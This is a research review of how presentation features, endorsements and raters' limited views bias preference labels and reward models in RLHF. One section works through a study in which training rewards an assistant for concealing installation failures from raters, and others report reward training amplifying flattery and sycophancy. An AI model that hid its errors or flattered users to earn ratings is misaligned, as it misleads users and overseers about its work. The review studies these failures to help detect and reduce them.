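Evaluations with machine judges sometimes hide the reasoning so it doesn't influence the result. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing its emotional-support chatbot, also named FACES, with an earlier system, FIRES. The judge, a Qwen model, saw the conversation, its images and the final responses. In three versions of the test, the researchers also cut each response to its first 30, 25 or 15 words.

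On the main set of 450 conversations, FACES won 94.7% of comparisons with the 30-word limit and 80.2% with the 15-word limit. On a second set of 300, its share fell from 95.7% to 62.0% with the shorter limit, while ties rose from 2.0% to 28.3%. Shorter excerpts gave the judge less text for telling the responses apart, and a 15-word limit can cut off a useful question or piece of advice at the end.

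FACES won with its reasoning hidden, so visible reasoning can't be the only source of its advantage. But all these views hide the reasoning, so they can't show how much displaying it would increase or reduce that advantage. To measure that, Ren and colleagues would need to give the judge the same full responses with the reasoning visible.

### Endorsements and a label with no information

Raters may also see what other people chose, for example in a count of likes. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested such endorsements on three decision models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. Decision models return a choice and its probability without writing an explanation. The three models judged 1,500 pairs in each of three tasks: which of two short texts was funnier, which chatbot response was more helpful and which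 summary was better.

In the endorsement test, the researchers placed a note above one text saying that 80% of previous readers had preferred it and a note above the other saying 20%, then swapped the notes. They had invented the percentages, and they told the models to judge only the text. A similar test used the notes "Human-written" and "AI-written".

The table's first two columns of figures show how many percentage points the probability of choosing a text rose when it had the first note instead of the second. The last two show how often the choice of text changed when the researchers swapped the endorsements and when they repeated an identical request.

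| Judge and task | Human or AI | 80% or 20% | Changed after swap | Changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, humour | 7.0 | 13.5 | 22.0% | 3.2% |
| Jev, helpfulness | 3.4 | 13.7 | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| Jev, summaries | 13.7 | 12.7 | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Clef Flash, humour | 3.6 | 4.8 | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Clef Flash, helpfulness | −0.2 (not significant) | 4.4 | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Clef Flash, summaries | 32.1 | 7.1 | 12.5% | 2.7% |
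| Perplexity, humour | 9.0 | 27.8 | 40.4% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity, helpfulness | 3.8 | 19.1 | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity, summaries | 7.0 | 22.6 | 34.2% | 0.0% |

Every model favoured the endorsed text in every task. Perplexity almost never changed its answer when a request was repeated, yet endorsements influenced it the most. A consistent judge can therefore still be influenced by irrelevant information. A note that an earlier automated judge had chosen the text generally had less influence than a reader endorsement.

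Author labels had much less effect when the models scored one text at a time, shifting scores by at most 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. Reader endorsements still raised scores by 3 to 21 points. An experiment that collects only scores could therefore miss an author-label effect that appears when the same model chooses between texts.

The researchers also ran a control in which both texts had the note "Not provided". This note gives no reason to prefer either text, but it adds the same headings, markers and instructions as the real notes. When Jev judged summaries, the authorship control lowered the probability of choosing the first text by 4.7 points compared with a request without notes, and the endorsement control lowered it by 4.3 points. Jev already tended to choose the second summary, and the extra formatting may have strengthened that tendency.

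Without this control, the formatting would distort the apparent effect of an endorsement. Suppose Jev gives the first summary a 50% chance with no notes, and the "Not provided" notes lower this to 45.7%. If the 12.7-point endorsement effect splits evenly around that figure, endorsing the first summary raises its chance to about 52%, and endorsing the second lowers it to about 39%. Compared with the original 50%, the first endorsement seems to add only 2 points and the second to subtract 11, but compared with the control, each shifts the chance by about 6 points.

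"Not provided" could still affect a judge, because it suggests that information about the author or other readers exists. An irrelevant note avoids that suggestion. Agrawal and Mamidi used one as the control in another test, where a note beside one text told the judge to choose it. The control note was of similar length and read "Administrative note: this is one option." Compared with the control, the instruction raised Perplexity's probability of choosing the second summary by 10.1 points, while most of its effects on Jev were small.

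## What raters say they value and what they choose

In experiments on labels, pictures and formatting, researchers infer what raters reward from changes in their choices. A platform could instead ask raters which qualities matter to them before they start, or have them explain each choice after making it. This would be cheaper, but people can misjudge what influences them, and their idea of an "informative" answer may not match anything a researcher can measure.

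### Stated priorities against ratings

PRISM, the dataset that supplied the answers for the speech experiment, lets researchers compare what people say they value with what they rate highly. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. They then held up to seven conversations. In the opening turn of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 participants with their 29,347 ratings.

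Almost everyone wanted helpful and factual answers (average importance 90 and 89), so the researchers used relative priorities, which show how far a person places one quality above the others. They matched seven qualities to features that a program can measure, and fitted this model:

rating = conversation average + Σₖ (βₖ + γₖ × priorityₖ) × featureₖ + other terms

Here βₖ is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature *k* when a person gives the quality average priority. This weight increases by γₖ for each standard deviation increase in the person's priority. The other terms adjust for the model that wrote the answer, the answer's position on the screen and five features the survey didn't ask about. If people reward what they say they value, γₖ should be positive.

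| Stated priority | Matching text feature | γ | Link with perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Safe | Phrases such as "seek professional help" | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Well written and coherent | Few broken-off endings, repetitions or invented turns | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases such as "others argue" | 0.10 | 0.08 |
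| Reflects my values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Creative and inspiring | Variety of vocabulary | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.30 | 0.01 |

The average γ was 0.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. None of the seven estimates was significant after correction for multiple tests, although helpfulness came closest.

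People may know what they reward, because the last column suggests that the features are poor measures of the qualities they stand for. For example, a false answer full of dates scores highly on the feature meant to represent factual answers. After each conversation, participants rated their chosen answer on the same qualities. The column shows how closely those ratings followed the matching feature, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match if nothing else mattered. Only coherence and viewpoints had a clear link, and even those links were weak.

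This check is also limited because participants rated only the answer they had chosen, and mostly gave it high marks. Nobody independently assessed whether the answers were accurate or their warnings appropriate.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other people's opinions, priorities and ratings matched more closely. They used half of the participants to estimate how safe, creative or factual each of the 21 models seemed, then tested the other half. The average γ was 0.85 for these opinions and 0.00 for the text features in the same analysis. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the agreement disappeared. People who especially value safe answers therefore seem to favour models that others consider safe. But the opinions describe whole models, not individual answers, and models seen as good on one quality tended to be seen as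 good on all of them.

### Length and specific requests

Length, which was not in the survey, had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that PRISM's models were instructed to keep their answers under 50 words, so raters may often have welcomed an extra sentence. In the French arena votes, length was also much more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among longer ones.

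What participants wrote about length was more closely related to their choices than their general priorities were. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in such requests. The figure was 0.68 when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Requests in the same conversation had no clear association with the weight on length.

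Chen and colleagues found these requests with keyword rules and had one person check a sample of 222 comments. About three quarters of the requests the rules flagged were real, but the rules missed roughly four fifths of all real requests. Even so, asking people whether they want shorter or longer answers looks more useful than asking how much they value informative ones.

Raters' comments and stated priorities did not help much to predict their individual choices. A model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding comments about length, formatting and refusals raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

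The study is observational and doesn't remove a channel, so the association with length may reflect extra content. To test people's self-knowledge more directly, researchers could ask them how much formatting matters to them, show them answers with and without it, and compare each person's reply with the change in their choices. This would take many judgments per person. In PRISM, where people had a median of six conversations, weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average.

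### Defending the rejected answer

Raters might explain their choices better just after making them, when they can point to the answer in front of them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if that answer was not the one they had chosen. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of those swaps at the time.

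Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of short answers from a public preference dataset released by Anthropic. Participants read the conversation and both answers, then chose the one they thought was better. On half of the trials, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. In four trials per person, this was the answer they had rejected. The page had no "A" or "B" label and no longer showed the other answer.

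In 91% of the 200 swapped trials, the justification didn't mention that anything was wrong. Language models then compared each justification with the two answers to see which one it described.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

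One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, the "morning star". The swapped answer wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, but the participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about the object's brightness.

A justification can therefore merely describe whatever text the rater is looking at, so researchers can't safely use it to infer which channel decided the vote. The same applies to the written reasons that readers and listeners gave in the speech experiment. More than a third of the justifications were too vague to help anyway.

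The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. When people gave a specific justification after an undetected swap, 62% of the justifications (69 of 111) described the answer they had originally chosen. These people seem to have remembered what they liked, even though they didn't report that it was missing. Others may have had a good reason for their choice and then forgotten which answer it applied to.

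Eleven participants reported at least one swap, and nine more noticed swaps but described them only in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that noticing a swap makes no difference to training if the rater doesn't object, because the wrong label stays in the data. But in ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the answers after the rater has chosen, so 91% isn't an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

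Wu did not show people the same pairs again without a swap, so the study doesn't establish whether their choices were arbitrary. Participants agreed with the collection's original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs were probably close, and a swap may be easier to miss when neither answer stands out. Language models coded the justifications, though Wu reports checking their classifications by hand.

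Raters' justifications may still accurately reflect their impressions. In PRISM, the qualities people gave as reasons for a choice closely matched how well they thought the answer did on those qualities, but had almost no association with the answer's measured features. Someone who chooses an answer for being "informative" may be describing a real impression without realising that the answer's length helped to create it. However, participants gave their reasons and impressions together after the conversation, so they may have made one fit the other.

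### One greeting, three ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters always have a preference to explain. They point out that RLHF depends on three assumptions: people have a preference about each answer, the task captures it, and combining many people's judgments recovers the signal. Other researchers have challenged the third assumption because people's values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues use decades of survey research to challenge the first two.

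In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers often had little connection. Many had apparently replied without holding an opinion. Other people form an opinion only when asked, from whatever is on their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first kind of reply a non-attitude and the second a constructed preference, and distinguish both from genuine preferences and from mistakes in using the scale. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality measure genuine preferences, and are more concerned about ambiguous questions and questions of value.

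In PRISM, one person wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the same reply each time ("Hi there! How can I help you today?"), and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of the rules for burying a geocache. A third gave 87 and 54 to the same cautious reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

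The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They excluded smaller differences, so these numbers don't show how common instability is. The classification relies on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

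They also report a broader figure, that in 136 of 683 pairs of similar prompts (19.9%), the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart. But in more than half of the 136, the answers weren't identical, so a difference in rating could be reasonable.

PRISM participants usually rated several answers to a prompt together, so identical answers may have appeared beside different alternatives. "Hi there!" may deserve a lower rating beside a warmer greeting than beside a broken one. If the other answers changed between occasions, some of the variation in ratings reflects the comparison rather than a lack of preference.

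Ghafouri and colleagues argue that instability also shifts overall results. In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings for prompts, the less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points lower on average. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards permissive judgments. Another possible cause is the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding these raters would produce a better reward model.

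### How stable is a choice that people repeat 68% of the time?

In the study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, people repeated their earlier choice in 68% of comparisons. Two very different kinds of rater could produce that figure. In one group, people have firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and toss a mental coin in the rest:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

In the other group, people lean the same way in every comparison and follow that leaning 80% of the time:

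0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

This difference matters for training because a steady leaning provides useful information, unlike a random choice. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses the same answer in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference.

Asking a third time wouldn't separate the two groups, because each would make the same choice all three times in 52% of comparisons. A fourth judgment would barely help, because the first group would make the same choice all four times in 44% of comparisons and the second in 41%. Many raters would also remember the pair by then. Letting raters say they have no preference is easier. Answers to opinion surveys change a lot when people can say "I don't know".

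### What people read before choosing

A choice can also be unstable because the rater didn't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so people had to move the pointer along the words to read them. The researchers used the pointer's path to estimate what each person read, for how long and in what order.

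People reread some of the text in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected answer in 25.4%. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected answer and 15.6 in the chosen one, mostly towards the end, which suggests that many had made up their minds before finishing.

Rereading was more common among people who agreed on the winner. Those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, and they read slightly more slowly. But the two groups didn't clearly differ in how much of the text they covered, so skimming doesn't necessarily produce unreliable votes. Three quarters of the people who reread anything finished by reading the answer they chose, which suggests rereading was often a final check rather than what decided the vote.

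In a channel ablation, attention data are mainly useful for showing whether raters received the channel at all. Suppose removing a safety warning from the last line of an answer doesn't change the votes. If most raters read the line, they probably gave it little weight, but if most stopped before it, the experiment provides almost no evidence of how much they value warnings. Attention data can also show whether a heading leads people to read the text below it more closely or lets them skip it.

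Some pilot participants complained that tracking the pointer slowed them down, and blurring the page makes its overall layout harder to take in. An eye tracker would therefore be better for studying formatting or pictures, though it is harder to use with hundreds of people at home. Neither method can show whether people understood what they read. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which would also encourage people to finish reading them.

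### Three explanations for the same channel effect

Suppose someone asks which of two phone plans would cost less, and adding a comparison table to one of two equally good answers raises its share of the vote from 50% to 65%. The effect has at least three possible explanations:

- The table is a source of bias. It makes the answer look careful but doesn't help anyone understand it, and raters may overlook a wrong price.
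- The table has a real benefit. It helps raters see which plan is cheaper.
- Raters form a preference on the spot. They had no reason to choose either answer, and the table gave them one.

The vote would be 65% in each case, so researchers need to measure something else as well.

| Added measurement | Bias | Real benefit | Preference formed on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the choice with slightly different wording | Mostly the same choice | Mostly the same choice | Choice often changes |
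| Ask questions about the plans | No better with the table | Better with the table | No better with the table |
| Put a wrong price in one answer | More errors accepted when only the wrong answer has a table | More errors found when both answers have a table | Table matters little once raters find the error |
| See which plan people choose a week later | No better with the table | Better with the table | No better with the table |

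The question's wording needs to change between repeats because a rater with no prior preference may base the choice on the table every time. "Which answer is better?" could become "Which answer would you rather receive?", though researchers would have to check that people treat the two questions as equivalent. Stable choices make the third explanation less likely, but they can't show whether the preference reflects a bias or a benefit.

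Comprehension and accuracy can do that. Measuring accuracy requires an outside criterion, such as the labels in the fact-checking experiments, while comprehension questions only need to cover what the answer says. A person can fully understand a wrong answer, so good comprehension doesn't rule out bias.

More than one explanation can be true at once, and comprehension and accuracy aren't enough to decide every case. If people still choose a warm voice after using it for a month, and do no worse on their tasks, there is little reason to call their preference a bias.

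Later use matters most when an answer feels good at first but may cause problems later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred two models trained on PRISM ratings to the original model, but the training had also made the models wordier and more likely to flatter users and seek a relationship with them. The researchers warn that people reward these traits in short evaluations even though they may be harmful over time. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversations, when a person whose business plan has just been praised, for example, can't yet know whether the advice was good.

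## What a reward model learns from a restricted view

Once a reward model's scores reflect a channel's effect on votes, even a modest effect can greatly change the answers.

### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

r = q + b × s

where *q* is the answer's quality, *s* is a presentation feature such as the amount of bold type, and *b* is the weight that the model learned to give this feature. Across answers, *q* and *s* are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *b* is 0.5 and two answers are equally good, the Bradley-Terry model gives the one with an extra standard deviation of bold type a 62% chance of winning.

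The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard deviation of *r* is √(1 + b²), so the expected score of the winner is m√(1 + b²), where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. Each extra point of *r* brings an average of 1/(1 + b²) points of *q* and b/(1 + b²) points of *s*. Multiplying these by the winner's expected score gives:

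expected gain in quality = m / √(1 + b²)

expected gain in the feature = b × m / √(1 + b²)

With 16 answers, *m* is about 1.77:

| Weight on the feature (b) | Gain in quality | Gain in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

When *b* is 0.5, the developer still gets 89% of the possible gain in quality, so a quality benchmark might show nothing wrong. But the typical chosen answer has more bold type than about 79% of the original answers. Choosing from more answers increases the gains in both quality and bold type and leaves their ratio at *b*.

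Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model that writes the answers. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. In this example, the average quality rises by 1/β and the feature by b/β. The ratio is again *b*, but the formula sets no limit on the feature's rise. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, pushed answers close to the maximum length the model could generate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses both best-of-n selection and penalised training for a different feature, agreement with a user's false belief.

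The calculation assumes that quality and presentation are independent, which they rarely are. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 16 answers will be 0.88 standard deviations longer than average even if the reward model gives length no weight. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove that raters rewarded length for its own sake. The calculation also treats the feature as worthless, although some presentation features help readers. It assumes a linear relationship between the feature and the score, an assumption that Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) reject for length in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Finally, it ignores the reward model's other errors, which also inflate the scores of the selected answers.

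### Training on labels with a known bias

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference for formatting. They removed every answer with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few hundred pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer always labeled as preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 other pairs that also differed only in formatting.

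| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The biased pairs have so much influence because the two answers differ only in formatting, so the reward model can learn nothing else from them. Human votes are much less consistent, as the weak link between bold type and winning in the French arena suggests. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a perfectly consistent rule from very few examples, but it doesn't show how strong a preference the model would learn from ordinary votes.

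Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train language models. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the language model learned from the best and worst. All the resulting models used more bold type and lists than the original model, even when the reward model had been trained on no biased pairs. Formatting increased more when the language model kept generating new answers during training, as in PPO and a repeated form of DPO. One round of repeated DPO with 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as ordinary DPO with 60,000.

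Later studies found similar growth in answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,343. A method that rescaled the reward to discourage unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The model therefore did not need much longer answers to make a large gain on that benchmark.

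*How2Everything* (2026) trained the same model to write step-by-step instructions with and without an added reward for matching the length of reference answers. With the reward, its answers averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.6. Without it, they averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0. The paper attributes the longer answers to "verbosity hacking", but some procedures may need more steps than the reference includes. Because the training reward and the benchmark score come from the same scoring method, people would have to judge the instructions to show whether the extra 18 points reflect better advice.

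### Correcting one feature can change another

A correction for length can also go too far. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model using scores from a separate model, called a critic, that favoured short answers even after accounting for correctness. With no correction, answers became 35.2% shorter. With three increasing strengths of correction, the change in length was −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. Since only the correction varied, this is good evidence that the reward's remaining dependence on length caused both the shortening and the lengthening.

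Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty can also affect features it was not meant to change. They trained a small Llama model with a standard reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, repeating each version four times. The table compares no penalty with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
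| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training favored confidence as a way to earn reward once longer answers were penalized. This may be partly because shorter answers have less room for hedging, which reward models tend to score lower. But shorter answers also leave less room to work towards a fact, and accuracy could have fallen for that reason alone.

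Removing one feature from a reward model's score can strengthen the effect of another, as the earlier calculation shows. If the model gives equal weight to quality and two independent presentation features, picking the best of 16 answers raises each by 1.02. Removing one presentation feature increases the gains in quality and the remaining feature to 1.25. In this simple case, the answers get better even though the remaining feature has more effect. Removing a feature can do harm when the features are correlated with each other or with quality.

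Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained model may write answers unlike those in the set. They surveyed 30 bias-correction papers and found none with enough evidence to rule out these harmful outcomes.

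They also retested one published correction on five reward models. Across all the answers, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This overall figure hid length preferences among answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers on a set of general requests, and all five favoured longer answers on mathematics problems.

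### When raters can't see something that matters

The problems so far came from raters rewarding something they could see. Problems can also arise when an important part of an AI system's work is hidden from them, as when someone rates ChatGPT's answer to a question without seeing the web pages it used.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this mathematically. The system's work produces a sequence of events, and the rater sees only an observation of it, such as a log. The rater estimates how likely each possible sequence is and judges the work by its expected value:

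inferred value = Σ (believed probability of each sequence) × (its true value)

Raters' choices follow a formula like the Bradley-Terry model's, applied to the values they infer. Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as judgments of what really happened, so with enough data it learns to reward work that looks good to the rater.

Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 points to the user, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it did nothing, so the rater values the log at −1.2. These numbers are invented, but Lang and colleagues analyse a similar case.

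| What the assistant does | True average value | Inferred average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

Training would favour hiding errors, even though this is worse for the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better than the best possible system and raters overestimate its work more. In this example, raters would stop rewarding the concealment only if they suspected a hidden failure at least two thirds of the time when they saw an empty log.

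The other kind of failure is overjustification, where the system reduces raters' underestimation of its work but does worse work as a result. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points and normally produces no message, while a long success report wastes attention and lowers the value by 2 points. If raters think there is only a 30% chance that silence means success, they value a silent success at 3 points and a reported one at 8. Training would favour the long report, although the silent success is worth 2 points more to the user.

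Lang and colleagues prove that a system that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures, provided the truly best system doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. These failures can arise without any intention to deceive, because training only has to favour whatever receives a higher score.

Better analysis can sometimes recover the true values if researchers know what raters believe, but not if different values would produce exactly the same votes. Suppose raters can't tell whether a successful installation involved hidden errors and consider both possibilities equally likely. Researchers can then learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the votes, so they couldn't distinguish values of 10 and 10 from 20 and 0, even with more votes. They can recover the values if the same steps also occur in other sequences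 that raters can distinguish, and votes on those sequences determine the missing values. Formally, this requires that any change to the values of individual steps alter at least one inferred value, unless the change adds the same amount to every sequence.

Accounting for the raters' beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because the votes hadn't fully determined the values. The simulations used artificial raters with known beliefs, and real people's beliefs are much harder to measure. However, when the votes contain enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

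*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to train the reward model only on what raters saw so that it can't link their votes to details they never saw. The model is meant to learn what raters value and apply this when it later sees the full record, but the argument for this is theoretical. *RLHS* (2025) extends the problem to consequences that raters can't foresee, such as whether advice they liked will work.

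### Reward models that ignore pictures

A reward model can also fail to use information it is given. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that judge written answers to questions about pictures. The pictures are part of the questions, so the results concern whether a reward model checks an answer against a picture, not whether it scores illustrated answers higher.

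Li and colleagues trained and tested a reward model on each of three datasets, then repeated both steps without the pictures. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred answer in new examples from the same dataset.

| Use of pictures | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 87.1% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Neither | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

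Removing the pictures made little difference because the text often revealed which answer was preferred. In POVID, for example, the rejected answers are good answers with false details added. A reward model could therefore learn to reject answers that contain irrelevant description, without checking the picture. Length was part of the problem, but text-only models remained accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

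These shortcuts failed on other datasets. The average accuracy of models trained with pictures fell from 91.4% on their own dataset to 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID was right 47.8% of the time in one such test, slightly worse than guessing.

Li and colleagues also split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model judged them correctly. Models trained with pictures were, on average, 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. This suggests that they relied on the same shortcuts as the text-only model, but some of the gap may come from pairs that are difficult or mislabelled.

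To reduce the reliance on text, the researchers trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gave each pair this weight:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

The loss is the penalty for predicting the wrong preference. When the main loss is 0.5, a text-only loss of 2.0 gives a weight of 0.8, while a text-only loss of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.17. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text isn't enough to predict the preference. Accuracy rose to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell by 1.2 points on familiar ones.

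The shortcuts also affected answer selection. Without selection, the score on one benchmark was 73.3. It fell to 69.6 when the ordinary POVID-trained model chose the best of 64 answers, and was 73.8 when the reweighted version chose. Selecting with a poor reward model can therefore be worse than not selecting. GPT-4o assigned these scores, so they don't directly measure human preference.

More recent models still have trouble with pictures. *MJ1* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the correct option in 70% to 76% of comparisons on a benchmark for judging text and images, and that the best open models did so in about 64%. To counter the models' reliance on text, *MJ1* trains a judge to describe the pictures first and then check each answer's claims against those descriptions.

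### Choosing the raters' view

People who collect preference data can match the rater's view to the user's, collect votes under several views, or deliberately remove a channel.

Matching makes sense when people will use a product in one form, as with voice assistants. But developers of voice assistants then need separate votes from listeners, who take longer than readers and choose winners on smaller rating gaps. A model trained this way may also do worse in other forms. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Japanese model partly on a translation of the listeners' votes that Cho and colleagues had collected. Its average score for spoken style rose from 2.91 to 2.97 out of 5, while its score on a written-style test fell from 3.97 to 3.78. Adding an instruction to answer in a spoken style raised the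 spoken-style score to 3.44. Each test had fewer than 40 questions and used a machine judge, so the small changes are uncertain.

The same study suggests trying an instruction before collecting new votes. The instruction alone cut the original model's answers from 326 words to 66, while training alone cut them only to 302. However, shortening the answers did little for their spoken style, since the instruction alone raised that score by only 0.03 points.

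The greater risk of matching raters' view to users' is that raters will miss the same faults. If users can't see that an assistant hid an error, raters with the same view will reward the concealment. Data collectors can reduce this risk by matching how the answer is delivered but giving raters extra ways to check it, such as a full log or a program they can run. The tradeoff is that raters may then prefer different answers than users who lack that information.

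Collecting votes under several views at least doubles the number of judgments if each view needs as many as before, but it lets researchers measure the channel effect and use the right preference for each product. Combining the votes without recording the view can hide these differences. For the request for a fish fact, readers and listeners had opposite preferences of almost equal strength, so the average would have looked like indifference.

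A reward model can take the view as an extra input, or developers can train a separate model for each view. *BaseReward* (2025) found that adding multimodal data didn't improve performance on text-only benchmarks, so it supports using separate models for text-only and multimodal tasks. Developers can also combine many cheap votes from people with a limited view and fewer votes from people who see everything, which Lang and colleagues suggest as an alternative to modelling raters' beliefs.

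Removing a channel makes the most sense when the channel can influence votes without helping users, as the model's name can when raters compare answers. Removing formatting is riskier because raters may lose something that helps them understand the answer, and the reward model may still not be neutral about formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on preference data without bold type still chose bold type 57.5% of the time. The test had 200 pairs, so the model could be close to neutral, but a reward model can't learn how to treat formatted answers from votes on plain text. Developers should therefore also remove formatting from the answers the reward model scores.

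Deleting formatted answers from existing data can discard much of it, whereas hiding formatting from raters keeps every pair of answers. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all pairs with bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A reward model with separate scores for quality and formatting kept all the data and reached 72.8%, with almost no preference for bold type or lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead adds pairs with counterfactual edits to weaken the link between a feature and winning.

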